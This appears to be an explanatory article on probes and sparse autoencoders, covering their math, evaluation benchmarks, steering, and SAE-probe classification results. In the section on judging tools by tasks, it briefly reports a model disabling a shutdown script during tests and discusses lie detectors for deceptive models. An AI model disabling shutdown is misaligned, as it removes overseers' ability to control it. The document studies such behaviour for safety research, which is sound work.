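# Practical uses of interpretability tools: what sparse features and probes deliver beyond explanation

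## What are probes and sparse features, and what else can they be used for?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Two of its standard tools are the probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks those numbers into a large set of simpler patterns called features. Researchers developed both to find out what a network represents. They now also use them for tasks that have little to do with explanation, such as sorting texts, watching deployed models for misuse, choosing training data, changing what a model writes, and looking for behaviour its developers did not intend. A task is called downstream if researchers can state and score it without mentioning interpretability. To be worth using on a downstream task, a probe or SAE has to beat a baseline,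 meaning the simpler or standard method.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers). Most of the tools discussed here take this vector from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its own output to it, so what it adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

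A single entry in an activation vector may not mean anything on its own. One could rotate the space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and get the same behaviour, so interpretability tools look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries. The choice of token also matters, because information in these models only flows forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) compares "The bar closes at 4" with "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the activation cannot yet reflect which kind of bar is meant, so no tool can find that information there.

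### Probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe for image-recognition networks and compared it to a thermometer, an instrument that takes a reading without affecting the thing it measures. For a yes-or-no property the probe is

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p works as a probability.

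To fit the probe, a researcher collects texts, labels each one as having the property or not, runs the model on them and stores the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a text with the property and −log(1 − p) for a text without it. The model does not change. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. An activation with 4,000 entries requires fitting only 4,001 numbers, and because the model computes the activation anyway, each later reading takes almost no extra compute. A probe that uses the whole activation is called a dense probe.

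A still simpler method needs no optimiser. Difference-in-means averages the activations of the examples with the property, averages those of the examples without it, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

The product v · h then gives a score. The direction v can differ considerably from the fitted w, because fitting also puts weight on entries that carry no information about the property but help cancel noise. The same v can also be used for steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. The simplest way is to replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

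The usual measure of a probe is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two positive texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative texts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", but anyone who uses the probe in practice must still choose one.

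### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its labels describe. The SAE came out of a different problem, that single neurons make little sense on their own. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition: a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, and gets away with it because few concepts occur at any one moment. An SAE tries to recover those directions from activations alone. Bricken and colleagues, and at almost the same time *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), established the method for language models. (The premise about neurons has since come under pressure: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026),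 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find neurons as sparse a basis as SAE features.)

The original design has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − c) + aᵢ)

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The encoder computes a strength zᵢ for each of m features, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength, then adds the results and a constant vector c to get an approximation ĥ of the activation h. The first term of the loss penalises the reconstruction error, which is the difference between h and ĥ. The second penalises the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training adjusts all the e, a, d and c over many activations. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion to decompose a layer of 512 neurons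 into as few as 512 and as many as 131,072 features. Typically, fewer than 1% of the features are active on a given input, according to *DECODE* (2026).

Penalising the total strength of features also weakens those that should be active. Many newer sparse autoencoders instead penalise the number of active features, and set a feature's strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

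Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. The formula supports this view because eᵢ has the same role as w. It also explains why each feature has two directions. The encoder direction eᵢ detects the feature and must screen out everything else that overlaps with it. The decoder direction dᵢ is what the feature contributes to the activation, and researchers usually take it as the feature's direction.

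Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which its strength exceeded 5. In a sample of texts, however, the feature stayed off for the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature came on in exactly those places. Such gaps are common enough to have a name, absorption. In a related problem, splitting, one concept is spread over several features. Someone who relies on a single feature to catch every instance of a concept can therefore miss a whole class of them.

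### How features get their labels

Training produces a numbered list of features without names. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the now-usual procedure for labeling them in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of text through the model being studied and recorded where each feature was active. They then showed a language model 40 short snippets per feature, with the activating tokens marked, and it wrote a one-sentence description. A scorer model used the description to predict which snippets activate the feature, so the score measures how well the description works as a classifier. The descriptions cost about $200 per million features, by their estimate. Showing only the strongest activations gives a label that is too narrow, while snippets spread evenly over all strengths can give one too vague to mean anything.

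Some features are easier to understand by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of input. Other methods label features without using text snippets. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model to describe a feature directly from its decoder direction. Jørgensen and Hansen match features to the topic tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts.

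A label is a guess about what a feature represents, and several studies have found labels that are wrong or imprecise. In a set of 722 annotated features, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) counts only 235 distinct labels, with "plural nouns" covering 101 features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested features whose labels describe a meaning on the same sentences in Serbian. The features failed to respond to the Serbian versions up to four times as often as they failed to respond to English rewordings, and the labels gave no indication of this. For practical work, it is safer to use the label to find a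 feature and then test that feature on labelled examples.

A probe needs labels and gives a score for one property, chosen in advance. An SAE takes far more compute to train, but it needs no labels and offers thousands of candidate concepts, including some that nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues combine the two in an SAE probe. They compute each feature's average strength on the positive and on the negative examples, keep the k features whose averages differ most (16 or 128 in most of their tests), and fit an ordinary linear probe to those k strengths instead of the raw activation.

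### Prediction, selection and control

Bricken and colleagues listed several practical uses in 2023, including monitoring a network for a particular feature and changing its behaviour by adjusting the feature's strength. The uses developed since then fall roughly into three groups.

When used for prediction, a probe or sparse feature gives a score for a text or for the model's own state. The score might indicate whether a request seeks help with a weapon or whether the model's answer is false. The alternatives are a text classifier or another language model that reads the conversation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, counts performance on unseen data against a relevant baseline as moderate evidence for this use. For stronger evidence, it calls for tests on different kinds of data and checks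 that no information about the answers leaked into training.

Selection means picking a few things out of many, such as training examples worth keeping or features that an auditor should look at first. Individual picks can be wrong without much harm. Selection is useful if the chosen set is better than one chosen at random or by a search that takes less effort.

Control means changing what the model does, by steering it towards a concept or removing one. The alternatives are prompting and fine-tuning, and a fair comparison has to include damage to the model's other abilities. A feature that helps with one task can hurt another. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of features that represent the language of a text. Strengthening them can make a model answer in a chosen language, while removing them from the vectors that a search engine compares can improve search across languages.

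A probe's score can also serve as a reward in training. This use starts as prediction, but training then changes the activations the probe takes as input, so they soon differ from any it was fitted on.

### What these uses take for granted

All of these uses require that the information is present in the activations, that the direction is specific to the concept and stays valid on new data, and that the tool works better than simpler alternatives. Controlling the model also requires that the model uses the information.

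Whether a network's activations contain some information is the easiest thing to check, but the result is also the easiest to overinterpret. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%. A good score can therefore reflect information that was already in the input. Failing to find information doesn't prove it is absent, because it may be in a form that a linear probe cannot detect or, with an SAE, in the reconstruction error.

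Specificity fails when something else in the data correlates with the label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single SAE feature that distinguished human from ChatGPT texts in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82. The feature fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so the feature was detecting an incidental formatting difference.

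Even a specific direction can fail under distribution shift, which occurs when the data a tool is used on differs from the data it was fitted on. Another feature in the same study detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

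Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe, rather than a sparse autoencoder (SAE), when the target is known, and with directions computed on the raw activations when the aim is control. They see a stronger case for an SAE when many questions can share one dictionary or when the goal is discovery. That seems right to me as a default, but it leaves open how often those conditions hold.

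### Why a good predictor need not be a good lever

A hypothetical model's activation has two entries. Both are 1 when the user writes formally and 0 otherwise, and the later layers use only the second to decide whether to answer formally. A probe with all its weight on the first entry has an AUC of 1, but adding to that entry doesn't change the answer. The researcher can't tell from the labels which entry the later layers use, because a probe on either entry fits them equally well.

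Real models behave in a similar way. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested directions for 50 concepts in four models of seven to nine billion parameters. They show that a small push along a direction changes the probability of words that express the concept by the product of three factors. Capacity is how much moving along the direction changes the output. Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the concept's words to become more likely. Alignment is whether the push favours those words over others. Because the factors multiply, one low value is enough to spoil the effect. Low capacity cut it by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while poor alignment could make the push suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

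Capacity was scarce, since in any given context the output was sensitive to a set of directions amounting to only about 1% of the activation's dimensions. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than fitted probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to the sensitive directions, the median steering effect rose by 17% to 118% depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. Much of the gap between how well probes detect a concept and how well they steer the model therefore came from which directions the fitting procedure happened to weight. Their measure counts words that express a concept, so it is less clear how the result applies to a concept like deception, which has no vocabulary of its own.

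In other cases, the gap between what a probe can read and what affects the model's behavior is complete. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports five families of factual concepts that a small nonlinear probe could recover from the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, although steering at that layer had no effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on agents that call software tools, in which a probe reached an AUC of 99% but the model still failed to act. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which directions make a model carry out a task even though applying the model's own output map to the activations does not reveal the answer.

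Successful steering also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction in question. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer by activating a previously inactive pathway. This is a serious failure for explanation, because the edit identifies the wrong mechanism. It may not matter to an engineer who only wants to change the answer, as long as the edit works on new inputs and doesn't affect the rest of the model's behaviour.

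## Do interpretability scores predict usefulness?

Researchers can't test a new SAE on every task it might be used for, so they usually compare SAEs by a few standard scores. These scores are quick to compute, and most don't require deciding what the SAE is for. They are a good guide for practical work only if SAEs with higher scores are also more useful.

### The standard scores

The oldest kind of score measures reconstruction. Explained variance compares the squared reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their average h̄:

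explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs activations perfectly and 0 for one that always outputs the average activation. A related score, loss recovered, measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remains when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations. However, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one active feature for each, and still give no insight into the model.

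Besides reconstruction, three of the eight scores in the SAEBench test suite matter most here. Automated interpretability is the score from the labelling procedure in the previous section, here the share of texts for which a feature's description correctly predicts whether the feature is active. Sparse probing fits an SAE probe to very few features, usually one, and measures how accurately it detects a property such as the language or sentiment of a text. Causal editing, measured with the RAVEL test, checks whether editing features can change one fact the model gives about a subject without changing others. For example, the test copies selected feature strengths from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second.

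Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that the best design depended on the score. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the other designs but did best on five of the eight scores. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them. Simple baselines also beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so an SAE that scores higher than other SAEs may still not be worth using.

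### SAEs with random parts

A probing accuracy of 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing what an SAE that had learned very little would score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built such SAEs by training dictionaries of 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B while holding one part at or near its random starting values. With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps its random direction and only the encoder learns. With a frozen encoder, each feature switches on in random contexts, apart from a learned threshold. A third version, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

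The headline comparison takes the best of these versions for each score. The frozen SAEs reached 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The scores for each version of one design, BatchTopK, are less even:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing (one feature) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
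| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single frozen version matched the trained SAE on everything. Across three model layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore improves these scores, but an SAE can achieve most of a trained SAE's score without it.

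The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because training can still change its directions. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a perpendicular component of length 0.6 that is set by training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which shrinks this component to about 0.31. The editing score then fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, still close to the trained SAE's scores. For probing, they suggest that the size of the dictionary explains much of the result. The test picks the best of tens of thousands of features for each property, and some of them will correlate with the property by chance.

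A second experiment used synthetic activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 active features, drawn from 3,200 possible directions. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 71%, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all among the most frequent.

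The exception was TopK, a design that keeps exactly the k strongest features on every input. It recovered 43% of the features in this setting and 99.9% when all features were equally common. BatchTopK, which spreads the same budget over a batch of inputs, found only 3 of the 3,200 features in that easier setting. TopK's success does not seem to extend to real activations, where its frozen versions came about as close to the trained SAE as those of the other designs. TopK's recovery also depends on k. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a different synthetic experiment in which raising k from 20 to 50 reduced it from 98.4% to 23.4%.

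The synthetic test is harder than real conditions in one respect. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the Gemma SAEs in the table had one for every fourteen, so the real features have more room to stay separate. The exact recovery rates may not apply to language models, but the experiment shows that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance even when most of its features are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves.

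### Random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and trained ordinary SAEs on the resulting activations. The randomised models predict text very badly, but in the larger ones, the SAE features got automated-interpretability scores similar to those from the trained network. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

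The likely reason is that a random network still passes on a lot of information about which token it received. A feature that is active on a single word is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in random models it stayed low. The standard score does not measure this difference, which is large in practice because a text search can do the same job as a feature that detects one word.

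In the smallest Pythia models, however, random networks scored clearly worse than trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess-playing networks, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that text is unusual because its concepts are already sparse before any network processes them.

### Which scores are reliable

David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later audited six of its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with the ground truth on synthetic data.

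Two scores did so badly that Chanin advises against using them. Both involve deleting the features linked to one concept. Spurious correlation removal tests whether the deletion removes a classifier's bias, such as treating gender as a sign of profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether the deletion harms only the classifier for that concept. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as training went on, which would wrongly suggest that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On the synthetic data, Chanin also built an ideal SAE that contained the true features exactly, but it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal.

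Sparse probing scores tracked SAE quality better. On synthetic data, SAEs whose features lay closer to the true ones generally scored higher, with rank correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9. The most reliable version of the test uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, while the original SAEBench version uses five. These correlations are compatible with the frozen-SAE results, because scores can rise with quality even if poor SAEs already score high. Scores can also get too close to the maximum to separate good SAEs from worse ones. In Chanin's synthetic test, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest probing tasks with 16 features, although some matched the true features considerably better than others.

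Scores are less reliable for comparing similar SAEs. Most work on SAEs modestly changes an existing design, so Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored highest in each of the three training runs. A developer who trains each variant once and picks the highest score is therefore choosing largely at random.

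### Whether the same features come back

Someone who wants to monitor or steer a model with a particular feature also needs to know whether that feature would reappear if they retrained the SAE. Chanin cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recur when two SAEs are trained identically except for the random seed.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, pairing their features one to one. A pair counted as a strict match if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction produced the same pair, both with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, strict matches rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a simpler ReLU design, they rose from 28% to 47%.

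An SAE can look finished on most standard scores while most of its individual features are still changing. Reconstruction and sparse probing scores were close to the reference from early on, and the smaller SAEs sometimes did better on sparse probing. Automated interpretability scores did not rise consistently with more data. Dropping the similarity requirement raises the share of matched features in the BatchTopK SAE to 67% at 5 million tokens, but features paired this way can mean very different things. In one pair, the smaller SAE's feature was labeled as being about medical topics, particularly cancer, and its partner as being about mathematical expressions and code.

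Even the strict figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random values. Independent runs would probably agree less.

In research summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, the features that changed between seeds carried little predictive information and lay in subspaces that recurred. A classifier that combines many features may therefore lose little when someone retrains the SAE. A safety rule that relies on one numbered feature is more fragile, because its maintainers would have to find a replacement feature and test the rule again.

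### Interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared interpretability scores with a practical use, steering a model, whereas the tests above compare scores with other scores or with a known truth. The team trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and measured each SAE's automated interpretability and how well its features steer the model.

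The steering test used a sample of 100 labelled features per SAE and strengthened each one while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the feature's concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. This method follows AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

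Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30. This correlation is roughly the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable one also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The more interpretable SAE was therefore better for steering in about 65% of pairs, which is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing an SAE.

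The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. At about 520 active features per token, it had disappeared or turned slightly negative. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Differences in sparsity may therefore account for part of the overall correlation.

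Many features hardly steer the model, whatever their label, so Wang and colleagues also looked for those that do. They strengthened one feature at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed. Selecting features with large changes roughly doubled the steering scores, for example from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B, which is still low on a scale that ends at 2. This gain fits Shafran and Geva's finding that steering works only along directions that the output is sensitive to.

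After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which adds noise that can hide a real relationship. A correlation of up to about 0.2 is still consistent with the data. A stronger relationship looks unlikely, so someone who needs features for steering should test their effect on the output directly. Wang and colleagues still expect readable descriptions to help with filtering and generating training data, and with finding concepts to steer towards.

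### Four claims that need different evidence

People mean different things by a "good" feature, and separating those meanings makes these studies easier to reconcile. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

| Claim | What it means | What strong evidence looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | The SAE finds the directions that really make up the activations | A close match to a known set of directions, which is possible only with synthetic data |
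| Meaning | The label correctly predicts when the feature is active or what it does | Tests on counterexamples and near misses, and a label that does not fit similar features equally well |
| Mechanism | The unedited model uses the feature in the way the explanation claims | Edits that change only the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other possible pathways |
| Utility | The feature helps with a stated task | Baselines with equally careful tuning and the same labels, tests on new kinds of data, and a check for side effects |

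By this standard, automated interpretability offers moderate evidence about meaning, since it tests a label on unseen texts. But the random texts it uses as negatives are easy to distinguish from those that activate the feature, so a vague label can still pass. Causal editing tests control over a few kinds of fact. None of the SAEBench scores tests mechanism, and they can't substitute for such a test. For example, the soft-frozen SAE edits facts as well as a trained SAE, even though its directions could change only a little during training.

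Mechanism is the hardest of the four to establish. Suppose a researcher changes some feature strengths from z to z′ and feeds the SAE's new output into the model. This also removes the reconstruction error, so any change in behaviour could come from either source. The remedy is to keep the original activation and add only the difference:

h′ = h + (z′₁ − z₁)d₁ + (z′₂ − z₂)d₂ + … + (z′ₘ − zₘ)dₘ

Even then, the result may be an activation that the model would never produce by itself. The opposite mistake is also possible. Deleting a feature that the model uses may have no visible effect if another pathway carries the same information and takes over.

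### The case for judging tools by tasks

If interpretability scores predict usefulness poorly, researchers could measure usefulness directly instead. Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for this in December 2025, when they announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They had spent much of 2024 reducing SAEs' reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and came to regard that as a mistake because nobody could say what a lower but still imperfect error would make possible. They learned more from concrete tasks, such as finding that SAE probes mostly did not perform better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data.

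Their alternative, pragmatic interpretability, starts from a real goal, such as catching a model that deceives its developers. The researcher then picks a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researcher that the goal had come closer. The task can be an engineering problem, but predicting what an intervention will do and then checking the prediction also counts.

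The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test environment and sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning instead of using an SAE or a probe, and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

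A proxy task can stop tracking the goal, just as explained variance did. Nanda and colleagues concede this, giving the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly admits in its reasoning that it is about to lie. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on real strategic deception. They recommend that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxies, but they don't explain how to notice that one has failed or who should check.

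The tests of SAE scores are a reasonable model for such a procedure. Korznikov and colleagues found the problem by building SAEs with random parts, and Chanin by building a perfect one. Both then checked whether the scores differed from those of ordinary SAEs. This is harder to do for the goals that Nanda and colleagues care about most, because nobody has a future deceptive model to test a lie detector on, or a detector that is known to be perfect.

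A different complaint is that the approach puts interpretability research at a disadvantage. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* distinguishes learning something about a model from improving a metric, and argues that in practice the metric soon becomes the only recognised measure of progress. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but the results have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it. Research that teaches something real but loses to a simple baseline then tends to disappear. The essay accepts that pragmatic work is neither useless nor incoherent, and mainly asks researchers to be open about which aim they are pursuing.

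In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the older goal of full mechanistic understanding. He grants that less ambitious approaches can deliver value sooner, but argues that full understanding would make it much easier to work out what is going on inside a model, and that the field is making progress towards it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* replies that the ambitious and pragmatic camps each miss something, though it credits the pragmatic camp with tying research to real behaviour and data.

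Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that reverse-engineering would work with more time. They accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to keep doing it. They also still consider SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. But they believe too many researchers choose projects out of curiosity and too few check early on whether the results help with anything.

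## Do sparse features make better classifiers than ordinary probes?

Sorting texts into two classes is a natural practical test for SAEs, because the results are easy to score and ordinary probes are a strong baseline that takes little compute. An SAE probe can't use any information that the SAE failed to reconstruct, but researchers hoped that better generalisation would more than make up for this loss.

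Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who tested sparse-feature probes at Google DeepMind in 2025, explain why these probes might generalize better by distinguishing three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples and fails on any new text. A spurious correlation holds on new texts of the same kind but fails on other kinds. The true signal holds on both. A dense probe has thousands of weights that can fit noise and faint correlations, while a probe on 16 features has only 16 weights and a constant. If those features represent concepts such as danger or profanity, the smaller probe should rely on the true signal and keep working on unfamiliar data.

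### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks include telling whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran each text through Google's Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token in layer 20, the layer where ordinary probes did best. They repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

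The SAE probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) use the k features whose average strengths differ most between positive and negative examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that this method is biased towards strong features. For example, a feature that averages 4 on positive examples and 1 on negative ones ranks above one that averages 0.5 and 0, even though the weaker feature never fires on a negative example. Citing Kantamneni and colleagues, they add that correcting for this bias helps only when k is below 32.

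The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the k strengths, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. In preliminary runs, probes improved with larger k and with less sparse SAEs, which have more features active at once, while dictionary size made little difference. The advantage of less sparse SAEs fits poorly with the idea that sparsity is what helps. The main experiments used the least sparse SAEs, with dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features, and set k to 16 or 128.

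The SAE probes were compared with five methods that use the raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activation's main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each method had ten settings to choose from.

### Choosing a method by validation score

With so many methods and datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues use a design they call a quiver of arrows. It simulates a practitioner who picks, for each dataset, the method that scores best on validation data, which is separate from the training and test data. The researchers ran this procedure once with only the baselines in the quiver and once with SAE probes added, then compared the AUC on the test data to measure how much adding SAE probes helps someone who already has the baselines.

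Choosing between a dense probe and an SAE probe by their test scores overstates performance, so the choice has to depend on validation data. Suppose both probes have a true AUC of 0.80, and chance independently moves each measured score up or down by 0.02 with equal probability. A researcher who reports the higher test score gets 0.82 in three cases out of four and 0.78 in the fourth, for an average of 0.81. Adding the SAE probe seems to improve AUC by 0.01, although it is no better than the dense probe. If the researcher chooses by validation score instead, the chosen probe's test score averages 0.80, because the luck that affected the choice does not carry over to the test data.

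A real advantage still raises the test average under this rule. If the SAE probe's true AUC is 0.90, its validation score is at least 0.88, so the rule selects it every time and that average becomes 0.90.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the study's lead authors Subhash and Josh, reports that they made this mistake themselves. SAE probes appeared to win on some very noisy datasets when they took the best test score. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell in advance which method would do better.

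### Results in easy and difficult conditions

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Average test performance fell slightly, since the procedure can choose a worse probe that happened to score higher on the validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit in this setting, because plenty of clean data is enough to train a good dense probe. They were more hopeful about four harder conditions.

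| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positives made up 5% to 95% of examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
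| Covariate shift | New languages, altered names or harder examples, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

The label-noise and covariate-shift tests compare two probes directly because the validation data there no longer resembles the test data. In the harder conditions, the quiver procedure selected SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, but they didn't improve the results.

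The covariate-shift result contradicts the original hypothesis most directly, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for its cause. They tested whether the probes relied on irrelevant features by taking eight features for each of three tasks, asking a language model to rank them by relevance, and dropping the least relevant. On two tasks, keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. They concluded that the third task, recognising politicians, needed all eight features.

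These gains were small compared with the loss caused by the shift. The "living room" feature, which failed on French text, suggests a different cause. It was relevant to the task, but it represented an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, so dropping other features could not fix it.

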